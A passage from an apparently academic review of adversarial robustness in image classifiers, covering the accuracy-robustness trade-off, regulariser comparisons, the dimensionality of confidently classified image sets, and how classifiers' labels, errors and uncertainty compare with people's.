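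Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that the trade-off can be inherent in the data. In their example, as Yang and colleagues describe it, one strong feature gives the correct label most of the time, say 95%, while thousands of weak features are each very slightly correlated with the correct label. The sum of 3,071 weak features with averages of $\pm0.05$ and a standard deviation of 1 gives the correct label 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.1 can reverse all these correlations, making the sum wrong 99.7% of the time. A classifier that has to withstand the attack must therefore ignore the weak features, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

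Yang and colleagues reply that real images differ from the example because its classes overlap, whereas the standard datasets meet the condition of their separation theorem. They conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off.

However, separation in a finite dataset is weaker evidence than it seems, because random points in thousands of dimensions are almost never close in every coordinate. Among 50,000 examples drawn from the distribution just described, the closest two with different labels would be nearly 4 apart in maximum distance, about 40 times the attacker's limit. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though no classifier can be both robust and 99.7% accurate on new examples.

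The labels provide a better argument against an inherent trade-off. The usual limits allow only changes that should leave people's answers the same, so human labelling is itself a robust classifier, and it usually agrees with the official labels on CIFAR-10. An inherent trade-off could then limit only accuracy beyond what people achieve, which leaves little room for a loss of 8 to 10 points. A network may still be unable to learn such a classifier from 50,000 images. The large differences between training and test robust accuracy suggest that much of the loss comes from having too few examples, and dropout combined with TRADES recovered a small part of it.

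### The methods side by side

The relative slopes and noise accuracies below come from Kim and Kratsios, and the CIFAR-10 robust accuracies from Yang and colleagues.

| Method | What it penalises or changes | Where it acts | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Large weights | Everywhere | Lower raw Lipschitz bound, but relative slope of 10.4 compared with 4.7 without it |
| Gaussian input noise | Average slope, weighted by uncertainty | Around training images, in random directions | No direct comparison; the derivation predicts little protection from attacks |
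| Jacobian penalty | Slope of the scores | At training images | Lower geometric complexity; a weak penalty left relative slope and noise accuracy almost unchanged |
| Gradient regularisation | Slope of the loss | At training images | Lipschitz constant from 425.7 to 28.5; robust accuracy of 21.3% |
| Spectral penalty or constraint | Largest stretch of each layer | Everywhere | Lower geometric complexity; smaller peak as networks widen |
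| Label smoothing | Score gaps above a target | At training images | Higher relative slope; no gain under noise |
| Mixup | Departure from blended labels | On lines between training images | Higher relative slope, but better accuracy under noise in convolutional networks |
| SAM | Sensitivity of the loss to the weights | At training images | Relative slope down 40%; no gain under noise on CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network |
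| Bend penalty | Uneven change in the margin | Around training images, in random directions | Accuracy under noise up 8 to 18 points |
| Adversarial training | Worst loss within a set distance | Around training images | Lipschitz constant of 26.2; robust accuracy of 43.5% |
| TRADES | Worst change in the probabilities | Around training images | Lipschitz constant down to 13.1; robust accuracy up to 48.6% |
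| Greater width | Nothing explicitly | Throughout training | Lipschitz bound from 756 at the peak to 106 |
| Randomised smoothing | Replaces one prediction with a vote | At every input, after training | A guaranteed radius, which depends on the noise and the vote |

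## How much of image space a learned category covers

Most of the regularisers compared so far act at or near the training images, but a classifier also labels images much further away, often with high confidence. In 2026 the researchers who proposed the perceptual manifold argued that this behaviour causes adversarial examples. A network's perceptual manifold for "cat" is the set of inputs it confidently labels as cats. If this set extends in nearly every direction of image space, they reason, then any picture of a dog lies close to it, and a small change is enough to make the network label the dog a cat. People would confidently recognise a cat in far fewer images.

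If the argument is right, networks with higher robust accuracy should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and those manifolds should lie further from a randomly chosen image. The 2026 team tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench.

### Sampling the set

For CIFAR-10, the team counted an input as confidently labelled if the network gave the class a probability of at least 90%. Nobody can list all such inputs, so the team collected samples with a search:

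1. Draw an image of pure static, with each of its 3,072 values chosen uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute how the logarithm of the class's probability changes with each value.
3. Move the image a small step in the direction that raises the probability, and clip any value that leaves the permitted range.
4. Repeat until the probability reaches 90%.

The search is much like an adversarial attack that starts from static and has no limit on how far the image can change. The team gathered up to a million samples for each class and network. The search failed for one class in each of two networks. The team left out networks with masked gradients because sampling them would have taken far more computation.

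### Two estimates of dimension

The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out over different directions. If $\lambda_i$ is their variance along the $i$-th principal direction, it equals

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i\lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The measure is exactly 20 when variance is equal in 20 directions and zero in all others. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) calls it a soft count, because a direction with tiny variance hardly changes it.

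The participation ratio can be misleading for curved sets. A wire bent through three dimensions can have a ratio near 3, although a single number fixes any position along it. The two-nearest-neighbours method looks at the samples locally instead. For each sample, it takes the distance $r_2$ to the second-nearest sample and divides it by the distance $r_1$ to the nearest. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the $d$-th power of its radius, so the nearest sample lies within $r_2/m$ with probability $m^{-d}$. Hence

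$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\le m\right)=1-m^{-d},$$

and the value of $d$ that best fits the observed ratios is the estimate. Half the ratios exceed 2 when $d=1$, but when $d=24$ half of them are below 1.03. The method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with $d$, so for large sets it gives only a lower bound.

### The measured dimensions

| Images | Available dimensions | Participation ratio |
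|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Network with 43% robust accuracy | 3,072 | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks, average over classes | 3,072 | about 250 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ResNet50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

The neighbour method gave about 24 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs and about 150 for the most robust networks. Both predictions held across the 18 networks, and also for a group of ImageNet networks at a lower confidence threshold of 80%.

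Nearly all the samples looked like static. The exceptions came from the most robust networks, in the classes with the lowest dimension. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses, classes with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. Even so, the robust networks' samples varied most in directions that overlapped only slightly more than chance with those in which photographs vary most.

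The team also sampled CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. The samples for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a caption of random letters both looked like static. The random letters describe nothing, so a high dimension is not specific to learned categories.

### From dimension to distance

To link dimension with distance, the team modelled the perceptual manifold as a filled ellipsoid with $d$ axes of half-lengths $r_1,\dots,r_d$, placed at random among images with $D$ values. A random image differs from the ellipsoid's centre by a mean square of 1/6 per value. In the $D-d$ directions where the ellipsoid has no width, that difference counts in full. In the other $d$ directions, the image lies about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid's own width covers part of the gap. The average squared distance is then roughly

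$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\Bigl(\max\bigl\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\bigr\}\Bigr)^2,\qquad R=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

A ball of radius $R$ has the same average squared distance from its centre as the ellipsoid, which justifies this choice of effective radius.

For an ellipsoid wide enough to make the second term zero, the squared distance in CIFAR-10's space is 2 when $d=3{,}060$, 470 when $d=250$ and 510 when $d=10$. The measured values ranged from almost zero for the networks with the highest dimension to about 600 for those with the lowest. Some exceed the model's maximum of 512, which may be because the search doesn't always take the shortest route and real perceptual manifolds need not be centred at random points.

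The second term matters more than the team suggests. A ball of radius 0.5 in all 3,072 dimensions has the maximum participation ratio, 3,072, because the ratio does not depend on size. Yet its average squared distance from a random image is about 490, only slightly less than the 511 for a ten-dimensional ellipsoid with the same half-lengths. The ball also fills less than one part in $10^{4000}$ of image space. A set with many dimensions comes close to most images only if it is also wide in those dimensions or has parts scattered throughout the space.

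A high-dimensional category doesn't necessarily take up an exponentially large volume. An ordinary ten-class network cannot assign a probability of 90% to two classes for the same image, so its classes each fill at most a tenth of the space on average, even if all of them have participation ratios near 3,060. A class could also consist of thin sheets that pass near every image but contain little volume.

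### Photographs and what people recognise

The figure of about 10 dimensions describes only photographs of a class, and people would assign other images to it too. They still see a cat when faint noise is added to every pixel of a cat photograph, and the noise can point in any direction in image space. Strictly speaking, the set of images that people would call a cat therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, like the network's set.

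Effective dimension can still be small, because the participation ratio gives little weight to faint noise. Suppose that photographs have variance 10 in each of ten directions, and that noise adds 0.001 in all 3,072. Then

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{(10\times10.001+3062\times0.001)^2}{10\times10.001^2+3062\times0.001^2}\approx10.6.$$

This noise typically moves each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by about eight brightness levels. Tripling the noise strength raises the ratio only to about 16.

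Other recognisable images would raise the participation ratio much more. Suppose a small cat always fills the same quarter of the picture, and the remaining 2,304 values are static. If the cat's quarter has variance 2.5 in each of ten directions, the participation ratio is about 600, although many people would presumably still see the cat. A critic who tried a similar construction online obtained about 250 dimensions with both estimators, roughly the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

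The participation ratio thus depends on which members of a set appear in the sample, and how often. The 2026 study used labelled photographs for people and the images that a search from static reached first for networks. The gap between 10 and 3,060 therefore reflects differences in sampling as well as differences between the two sets. However, no choice of recognisable pictures would make the network's samples look like cats, so people and networks do disagree about static, even if the size of that disagreement in dimensions is uncertain.

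### The effect of starting from static

A finite sample understates the participation ratio. When the sample includes every pixel, the approximation of Chun and colleagues reduces to

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}}\approx\frac1N+\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

for $N$ images. A million images of pure static would therefore give about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 131,000 for ImageNet. These are nearly the same as the values for ordinary networks. By this measure, the search left the static almost unchanged.

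One would expect this if almost every image of static is very close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat, and likewise for any other class. The measured distances support this explanation, since they approach zero for the networks with the highest dimension. If so, the figure of 3,060 adds little to what the distance already shows, because it mostly reflects the spread of the starting images.

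The online critic repeated the search from images of one uniform colour and obtained a participation ratio of about 3, and about 13 dimensions by the neighbour method. The critic did not consider these the correct dimensions either, but this informal check shows that the starting images can change the estimate a thousandfold. The 2026 team started some searches from photographs and found distances slightly shorter than those from static, but closely tracking them. That check supports using static to compare distances, but it did not test the estimates of dimension.

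An earlier method avoids static. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, two of whom later belonged to the 2026 team, took a training photograph from another class and drew a random flat slice of image space through it. They then searched the slice for an image that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% probability. Two flat sets generally meet only when their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space, which is why a random line in ordinary space almost always meets a plane but almost always misses another line. By the same rule, if the search in 3072-dimensional image space starts to succeed in slices of $d^*$ dimensions, the class has an effective dimension of about $3072-d^*$.

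By this method, every class had more than 3,000 dimensions for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, so the high estimate for ordinary networks does not come only from starting with static. The slice estimate depends on how large the class looks from the starting photograph, so it measures something different from the participation ratio. A nearby set of moderate size can look as large as a distant large one.

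### Does lower dimension cause robustness?

The correlation across the 18 networks has several possible explanations. Most of the robust networks' robustness comes from adversarial training. Small changes to an image are less likely to change their labels, so a search that starts from static has to make larger changes before it reaches 90% confidence. If those changes share a pattern, the participation ratio falls.

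The participation ratio can fall sharply even when the images are still mostly random static. Static has variance 1/12 in every direction. If the search adds variance 6 in the same ten directions, the total variance rises by less than a quarter, but the participation ratio drops from 3,072 to about 255. Low dimension could therefore be a consequence of robustness, or of the training that produced it. The link between dimension and distance has the same weakness, because a longer search has more opportunity to impose a pattern.

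The fixed confidence threshold may exaggerate the trend. When robust networks classify ImageNet photographs correctly, they typically assign the correct label a probability of only 60% to 70%, compared with 85% or more for many ordinary networks. A threshold of 80% therefore excludes many of a robust network's correct answers. Scaling up the scores would bring more images into the set without changing any labels. In the earlier example with scores for dog, cat and truck, the picture falls just short of the 90% threshold, but doubling the scores would put it inside the dog manifold.

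Older measurements suggest the opposite. Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional classes were more accurate on images with random noise and on 15 kinds of common image damage. Wider networks and larger training sets also produced higher dimensions, while training on random labels produced lower ones. However, averaging the predictions of several networks improved accuracy and lowered the dimension. The two sets of results can both be correct, because these tests didn't involve adversarial attacks and measuring with slices uses a different definition of dimension, but low dimension is not a general sign of a better classifier.

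The team did not train any of the 18 networks specifically to have low-dimensional classes. Training networks to have them by some means other than adversarial training, and then measuring robust accuracy, would be a much stronger test of whether low-dimensional classes make a network robust. Comparing networks after rescaling their scores to similar confidence on photographs would also be a much stronger test.

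### Earlier geometric explanations

Earlier geometric accounts looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data or the input space instead of the network's categories. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used an artificial task in which a network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

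They explained this by how area is distributed on the sphere. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole. But nearly all the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, so even a cap that covers a small share of the area is close to most points. If a network errs on a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt n$ in $n$ dimensions. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10, and doubling it would require fewer than two errors in a million.

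On real images, a network's errors can lie much closer to the data than geometry requires. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images but lay 6.59 away on average. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors lay only 1.3 away on average.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a bound for images with values between 0 and 1. Let $U$ be the highest density of a class, compared with images spread evenly over the whole space. If the classifier assigns at most half the space to that class, then a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

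$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

(The paper prints $2\pi$ in the exponent, but its derivation gives $\pi$.) For evenly spread images, $U=1$, and over 99% of them have such an example within a distance of 1. But if a class occupied only half the range of each of the 3,072 values, $U$ would be at least $2^{3072}$, and the bound would guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 26, almost half the longest diagonal of the space.

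Shafahi and colleagues also showed that adding pixels doesn't necessarily make robustness harder to achieve. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles both the Euclidean length of the image and the Euclidean change needed to fool the best possible classifier. Digits enlarged to 3,136 values were also much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 images with 3,072, with or without adversarial training. They attributed the difference to the greater complexity of photographs.

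*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate on small parts of the input space, and that a stronger form of concentration guarantees one. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to several resolutions. As the resolution rose, the classes took up an exponentially smaller share of the space, which undermines the assumption behind the proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable. But attacks became easier on both robust and ordinary networks. The paper leaves open whether the cause lies in the data or in the networks.

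If every class's perceptual manifold lies close to every image, an attacker who wants a particular wrong label should need only slightly more distortion than one who will accept any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the extra distortion was small and shrank as resolution rose. Their attacks started from real images, so the results support this idea without relying on static or on an estimate of dimension.

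Some categories are closer to an image than others. In the 50 closest directions around each CIFAR-10 test image, Paiton and colleagues usually found fewer classes for an ordinary network than for an adversarially trained one. For eight of the ten original labels, a few classes also dominated more in the ordinary network than in the adversarially trained one.

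## How closely classifiers agree with people, and whether more data helps

To find out how far a classifier's labels depart from people's, researchers have to show both the same images. A classifier can agree with people in at least four ways, and one kind of agreement does not guarantee another:

- It can give an image the same label.
- It can make its mistakes on the same images, or choose the same wrong label.
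- It can spread its probabilities over several classes for the images that divide people.
- When someone alters an image, its answer can change or stay the same as people's do.

If a person and a network each label 95% of a set of photographs correctly, at least 90% of the set must be labelled correctly by both. They therefore appear to agree closely, but their mistakes may fall on entirely different photographs.

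### Labels for disputed images

Good classifiers and people usually label ordinary photographs the same way, so Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made images that different classifiers label differently. They compared four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two at a time. For each pair of networks, they chose two classes, such as lion and race car, and searched for an image that one network confidently labels a lion and the other a race car. The search adjusted the inputs of an image-generating network instead of individual pixels, so the images contain object-like shapes rather than static. They made three images for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, for a total of 1,008.

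Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image. Each network matched individual people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to target it. The majority answer of the other nine people who saw an image matched an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The figures near 50% are weaker evidence than they look. The two networks always gave opposite answers to a two-way choice, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. The average over the four networks therefore had to be about 50%, no matter how well the networks agree with people on ordinary photographs.

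The experiment could have shown one network doing much better than the rest. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose answers followed one of the networks, with realistic noise, that network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers. No network came close to that with real people. Agreement also stayed near 50% on images that all ten people labelled alike, so ambiguous images cannot explain the low agreement.

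Better evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks, which were not used to make the images, so nothing pushed their average towards 50%. Their answers matched people's 67.3% of the time on average (range 60.7% to 73.2%), whereas one person's answers matched another's 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the networks' agreement with people exceeded chance by a little over half as much as people's agreement with each other did. The networks' answers matched each other only 67.2% of the time, so the networks did not share some alternative way of dividing up the images.

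The 14-point gap could be smaller on other images. The search selected images that at least one robust network labels differently from most people, and networks with similar training may share some of those errors. Nobody can run the same search against an individual person, so the images could not be selected for any one observer's errors.

Across the 17 networks, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with size, ordinary accuracy or robust accuracy (correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15), although only a strong relationship would be detectable with so few networks. It is plausible that higher robust accuracy does not improve agreement, because adversarial training constrains labels only near the training photographs.

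### Errors on the same images

Distorted photographs cause enough mistakes in both people and networks to compare them. The usual measure is error consistency. It starts from the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and corrects it for the share expected by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

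Two independent observers who are each right 80% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the images. If the observed figure is 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15, nine adults and five networks. On photographs covered with random black and white dots, the average consistency was 0.361 between people of different age groups but only 0.127 between networks and people. Even children aged 4 to 6 tended to fail on the same images as adults.

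The comparison also depends on how hard the images are. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed human answers that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021. The data covered 65 combinations of distortion and strength. Xu, Dickens and colleagues grouped these by how much they lowered people's accuracy, because distortions such as blur and loss of contrast have no other common scale. They also counted how often two observers who both mislabelled an image chose the same wrong label.

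With moderate distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, although the transformers were typically more accurate on clear images. With severe distortion, the transformers made the more human-like errors. CLIP and BLIP, which learn from pictures paired with text, ranked high at both levels of distortion. No network agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other at either level.

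### Uncertainty about ambiguous images

A classifier that has learned how people label pictures should be less confident about the ones they disagree on. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested this with eight networks on two datasets. For CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues collected about 51 human judgments of each image in the CIFAR-10 test set. FER+ contains small grey photographs of faces, each labelled by up to ten people who chose from eight expressions.

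Singh and Pakrashi count people and networks as aligned on an image if both groups are unanimous or both are divided. By this definition, the two groups were aligned on 47.0% of the CIFAR-10H images and 61.3% of the FER+ images. On half of the CIFAR-10H images, people disagreed with each other while all eight networks gave the same label.

This definition probably exaggerates the mismatch on CIFAR-10H, because 51 people have many more chances to disagree than eight networks. If every answer had an independent 2% chance of differing from the usual one, all 51 people would agree on about 36% of images and all eight networks on about 85%. The measured shares were 35.7% for people and 83.5% for networks, so the different numbers of observers could alone produce a gap of this size.

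Comparing labels also hides what a network has learned about ambiguity. If people split 60 to 40 on an image, eight networks that had learned this split perfectly would still all return the majority label. This problem also applies to FER+, even though the numbers of people and networks are similar in that comparison.

Comparing entropies avoids both problems. Entropy is zero when all the answers, or all of a network's probability, fall on one class, and it rises as they spread out. The rank correlation between a network's entropy and people's was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+. The networks therefore tended to be somewhat less confident about images that people disagreed on, but not consistently. Chance variation in the human answers limits how high the correlation could be, especially on CIFAR-10H, where many disagreements may consist of one or two stray answers out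 of 51. Singh and Pakrashi do not report how well one half of the human answers predicts the other half, which would show how high a correlation was possible.

High confidence also did a poor job of filtering out ambiguous images. The networks' average confidence exceeded 0.95 on 84% of the CIFAR-10H images. The human labels for those images had an average entropy of 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.075 for the whole set. On FER+, the same threshold reduced the average entropy from 0.247 to 0.156.

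### Responses to altered images

Experiments with altered images provide the best evidence that robust networks share something with human vision. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks to design changes to photographs, then showed people each result for a fifth of a second. Participants chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

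Image changes designed to fool an ordinary network hardly affected people. But changes designed using an adversarially trained network, with a Euclidean length of up to 30, made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original category. When these changes were designed to make the network choose a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of that category, within the same distance, had no such effect.

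A distance of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and people's answers withstand random noise of that size. But it is large compared with the usual limits for adversarial examples: spread evenly over all 150,528 values, it changes each one by about 20 brightness levels, five times the limit of 4/255. The experiment is therefore consistent with the assumption that people's labels stay the same within the usual limits. It also shows that people's labels, like a network's, are far less stable under well-chosen changes than under random ones. People still needed a change about twice as large as the robust networks did for the same effect.

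In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the opposite mismatch, in which a network's response stays the same but a person's changes. They adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a photograph did. All later layers then respond similarly to the two images, so the network gives both the same label. They call such an image a model metamer.

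When people chose among 16 categories, their recognition of metamers from the last layers of ordinary networks fell to near chance. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable, while training on random changes of the same size did not. Metamers from the late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images in every network.

These results help to explain why robust accuracy is a poor guide to human agreement. Adversarial training does not directly penalise a network for keeping the same label where people would see a different object or no object at all. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how easily people recognised their metamers was only 0.31, which was not significant. Two variants of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people much more easily recognised the metamers of the variant that filtered out fine detail before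 reducing the resolution of its internal signals.

Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise an ordinary network's late-layer metamers, and the ones they did recognise were largely those that people recognised. Much of the mismatch between networks and people is therefore specific to individual networks. We would expect this if the training images leave much of the classifier undetermined and the rest varies from network to network. The disputed images also suggest this, since networks agreed with people more often on images made to target other networks.

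### Predictive patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. This is a reason to doubt that enough additional training photographs would remove the disagreement between classifiers and people, as they should if gaps between the training examples were its only cause.

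A feature, in the definition that Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, restates, is a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, with mean zero and variance one. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, the feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is high on average. Its robust usefulness is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}y f(x+\delta)\Bigr],$$

the same average after the most damaging permitted change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but loses its usefulness under attack. The sum of thousands of weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example behaves in this way.

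To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and pick a target class at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the photograph slightly so that a trained network labels it "cat".
3. Store the altered picture, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on many such pictures, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

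*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that networks trained only on adversarial images classified new natural images well, even though the visible objects in the training images gave no information about the labels. The slight alterations to those images must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes a second version of the experiment, in which the visible object also predicted the new label, but in a way that was misleading for natural images. The new network still learned the non-robust features in the alterations.

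Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse test, using a robust network to build a training set without most of the non-robust features. Ordinary training on this set produced networks that were harder to attack but less accurate on natural images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that non-robust features can account for much of a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

More photographs from the same source would contain the same patterns, which would still predict the labels, so ordinary training would not lead a classifier to ignore them. Schmidt and colleagues' theorems imply that extra data can help when training also requires the classifier to be stable under small changes, but the benefit then comes partly from that requirement.

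Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. They resemble the network-specific mismatches that Feather and colleagues found. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that some of the disagreement between classifiers and people comes from the data, but it doesn't establish how much.

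It is also unclear how foreign these patterns are to human perception. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that many non-robust features are entangled with meaningful ones and merely look like noise when an attack isolates them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* asks whether people would use these patterns if they could see them. If they would, a network that relies on the patterns might be detecting a real sign of the class, though its labels would still differ from the ones people actually give.

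### How much people and networks see

Relative to their performance on clear pictures, five-year-olds recognise distorted objects about as reliably as adults. To judge how much visual experience this takes, Huber and colleagues estimated in 2022 how many images people have seen. By the age of five, a child has been awake for about 99 million seconds and has fixed its gaze about 254 million times. Successive views are often nearly identical, so they also made lower estimates, counting one new image roughly every second or every eight seconds.

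They also showed people and networks pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that matched the shape, out of those that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Learner | Images seen | Total, counting every fixation or repetition | Choices based on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4–6 | 11 to 85 million | 254 million | 88% |
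| Children aged 13–15 | 32 to 259 million | 779 million | 93% |
| Adults | 84 to 675 million | 2.0 billion | 97% |
| VGG-19 | 1.28 million | 95 million | 8% |
| ResNeXt | 1.28 million | 115 million | 26% |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million | 57% |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million | 56% |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion | 35% or 45% |

(For SWAG, the paper prints 45% for shape and 65% for texture, which cannot both be right.)

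Young children clearly outperformed the two networks trained on 1.28 million images when the pictures were distorted. SWAG performed about as well as 13- to 15-year-olds, but its training involved more than nine times as many image presentations as the total number of fixations these teenagers had made. BiT-M is a partial exception, since it was about as robust as a child of six or seven after training on 14 million different images. A child of that age has seen at least as many if every waking second counts as a new image. The size of the human advantage therefore depends heavily on how one counts the images that people and networks have seen.

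*How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021) estimated that the self-supervised algorithms of the time, which learn without labels, would need orders of magnitude more human-like visual experience than a person gets in a lifetime to recognise ImageNet objects as well as people do. This is a long extrapolation, since the available recordings of such experience covered only 54 days.

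The gap can disappear when networks are first trained on a broad set of images. In *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) taught people and networks to sort unfamiliar computer-generated objects into three categories. Both trained on the same 36 images six times, with feedback, and then classified new images. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet as a rough substitute for a person's previous experience.

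By the end, people classified 75.4% of the new images correctly. Three older convolutional networks averaged 74.6% at their best, and three newer networks averaged 83.1%. The human average covers only seven of the 12 participants, because the analysis left out one who started above chance and four who showed no clear learning. Including those four would probably have made the networks look even better compared with people.

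People and networks reached these results differently. People did equally well on training images and new ones throughout, differing by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The networks' difference was between 5 and 26 points, because they first learned the particular training images and only later became good at new ones. A small training set therefore does not by itself make a network less accurate than a person, if the network already has suitable knowledge for the task. The experiment did not test the networks' errors on individual images or their response to small alterations.

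### Larger datasets and more answers per image

Larger datasets have almost closed the gap between networks and people in accuracy on distorted images. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best networks had essentially caught up, and Huber and colleagues confirmed this with networks trained on at least 14 million images. However, networks still made different errors from people, and the average error consistency of 0.127 between the two includes these large-scale networks.

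The preference for shape follows a similar pattern. It was much higher in the network trained on 14 million images than in those trained on 1.28 million, but no higher with 3.6 billion. These networks also differ in size, architecture and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data. It does make it unlikely that more photographs alone would raise the figure to the 88% found in young children.

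Feather and colleagues also tested five networks trained on larger datasets, and people still could not recognise the metamers from their late layers. Across a wider set of networks, those that were more accurate on unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, did not tend to have more recognisable metamers. Training on images with altered textures, which strengthens a network's preference for shape, did not make the metamers more recognisable either.

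In the study by Xu and colleagues, CLIP and BLIP made human-like errors, which is the best sign that richer training helps. Both models learn from text as well as images, so their advantage could come from information about objects in the text rather than from the number of images. They still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

Asking more people to label each image adds information that more images with one label each do not directly supply. If 60% of people call a picture a deer, for example, the training target for "deer" would be 60% instead of 100%. Peterson and colleagues created CIFAR-10H partly for this purpose. Singh and Pakrashi trained all their networks on single labels and regard the networks' overconfidence as the expected result.

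In their experiments, the correlation with human entropy was higher on FER+, where the training labels were majority votes among several people, than on CIFAR-10H, where they were not. This is weak evidence that the source of the labels matters, because people also disagree much more about facial expressions than about CIFAR-10 photographs, which leaves more variation in human entropy for a network's uncertainty to match.

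A different training objective may also help. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators showed a human-like preference for shape, near-human accuracy on distorted images and errors much like people's. Such models learn what images of a class look like as well as how to tell classes apart. Nobody had yet tested whether this training brings their category boundaries closer to people's on ImageNet.

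### Multimodal models in 2026

Recent multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, differ in size and training from the classifiers in most of these experiments. Most 2026 comparisons with people use tasks other than image classification.

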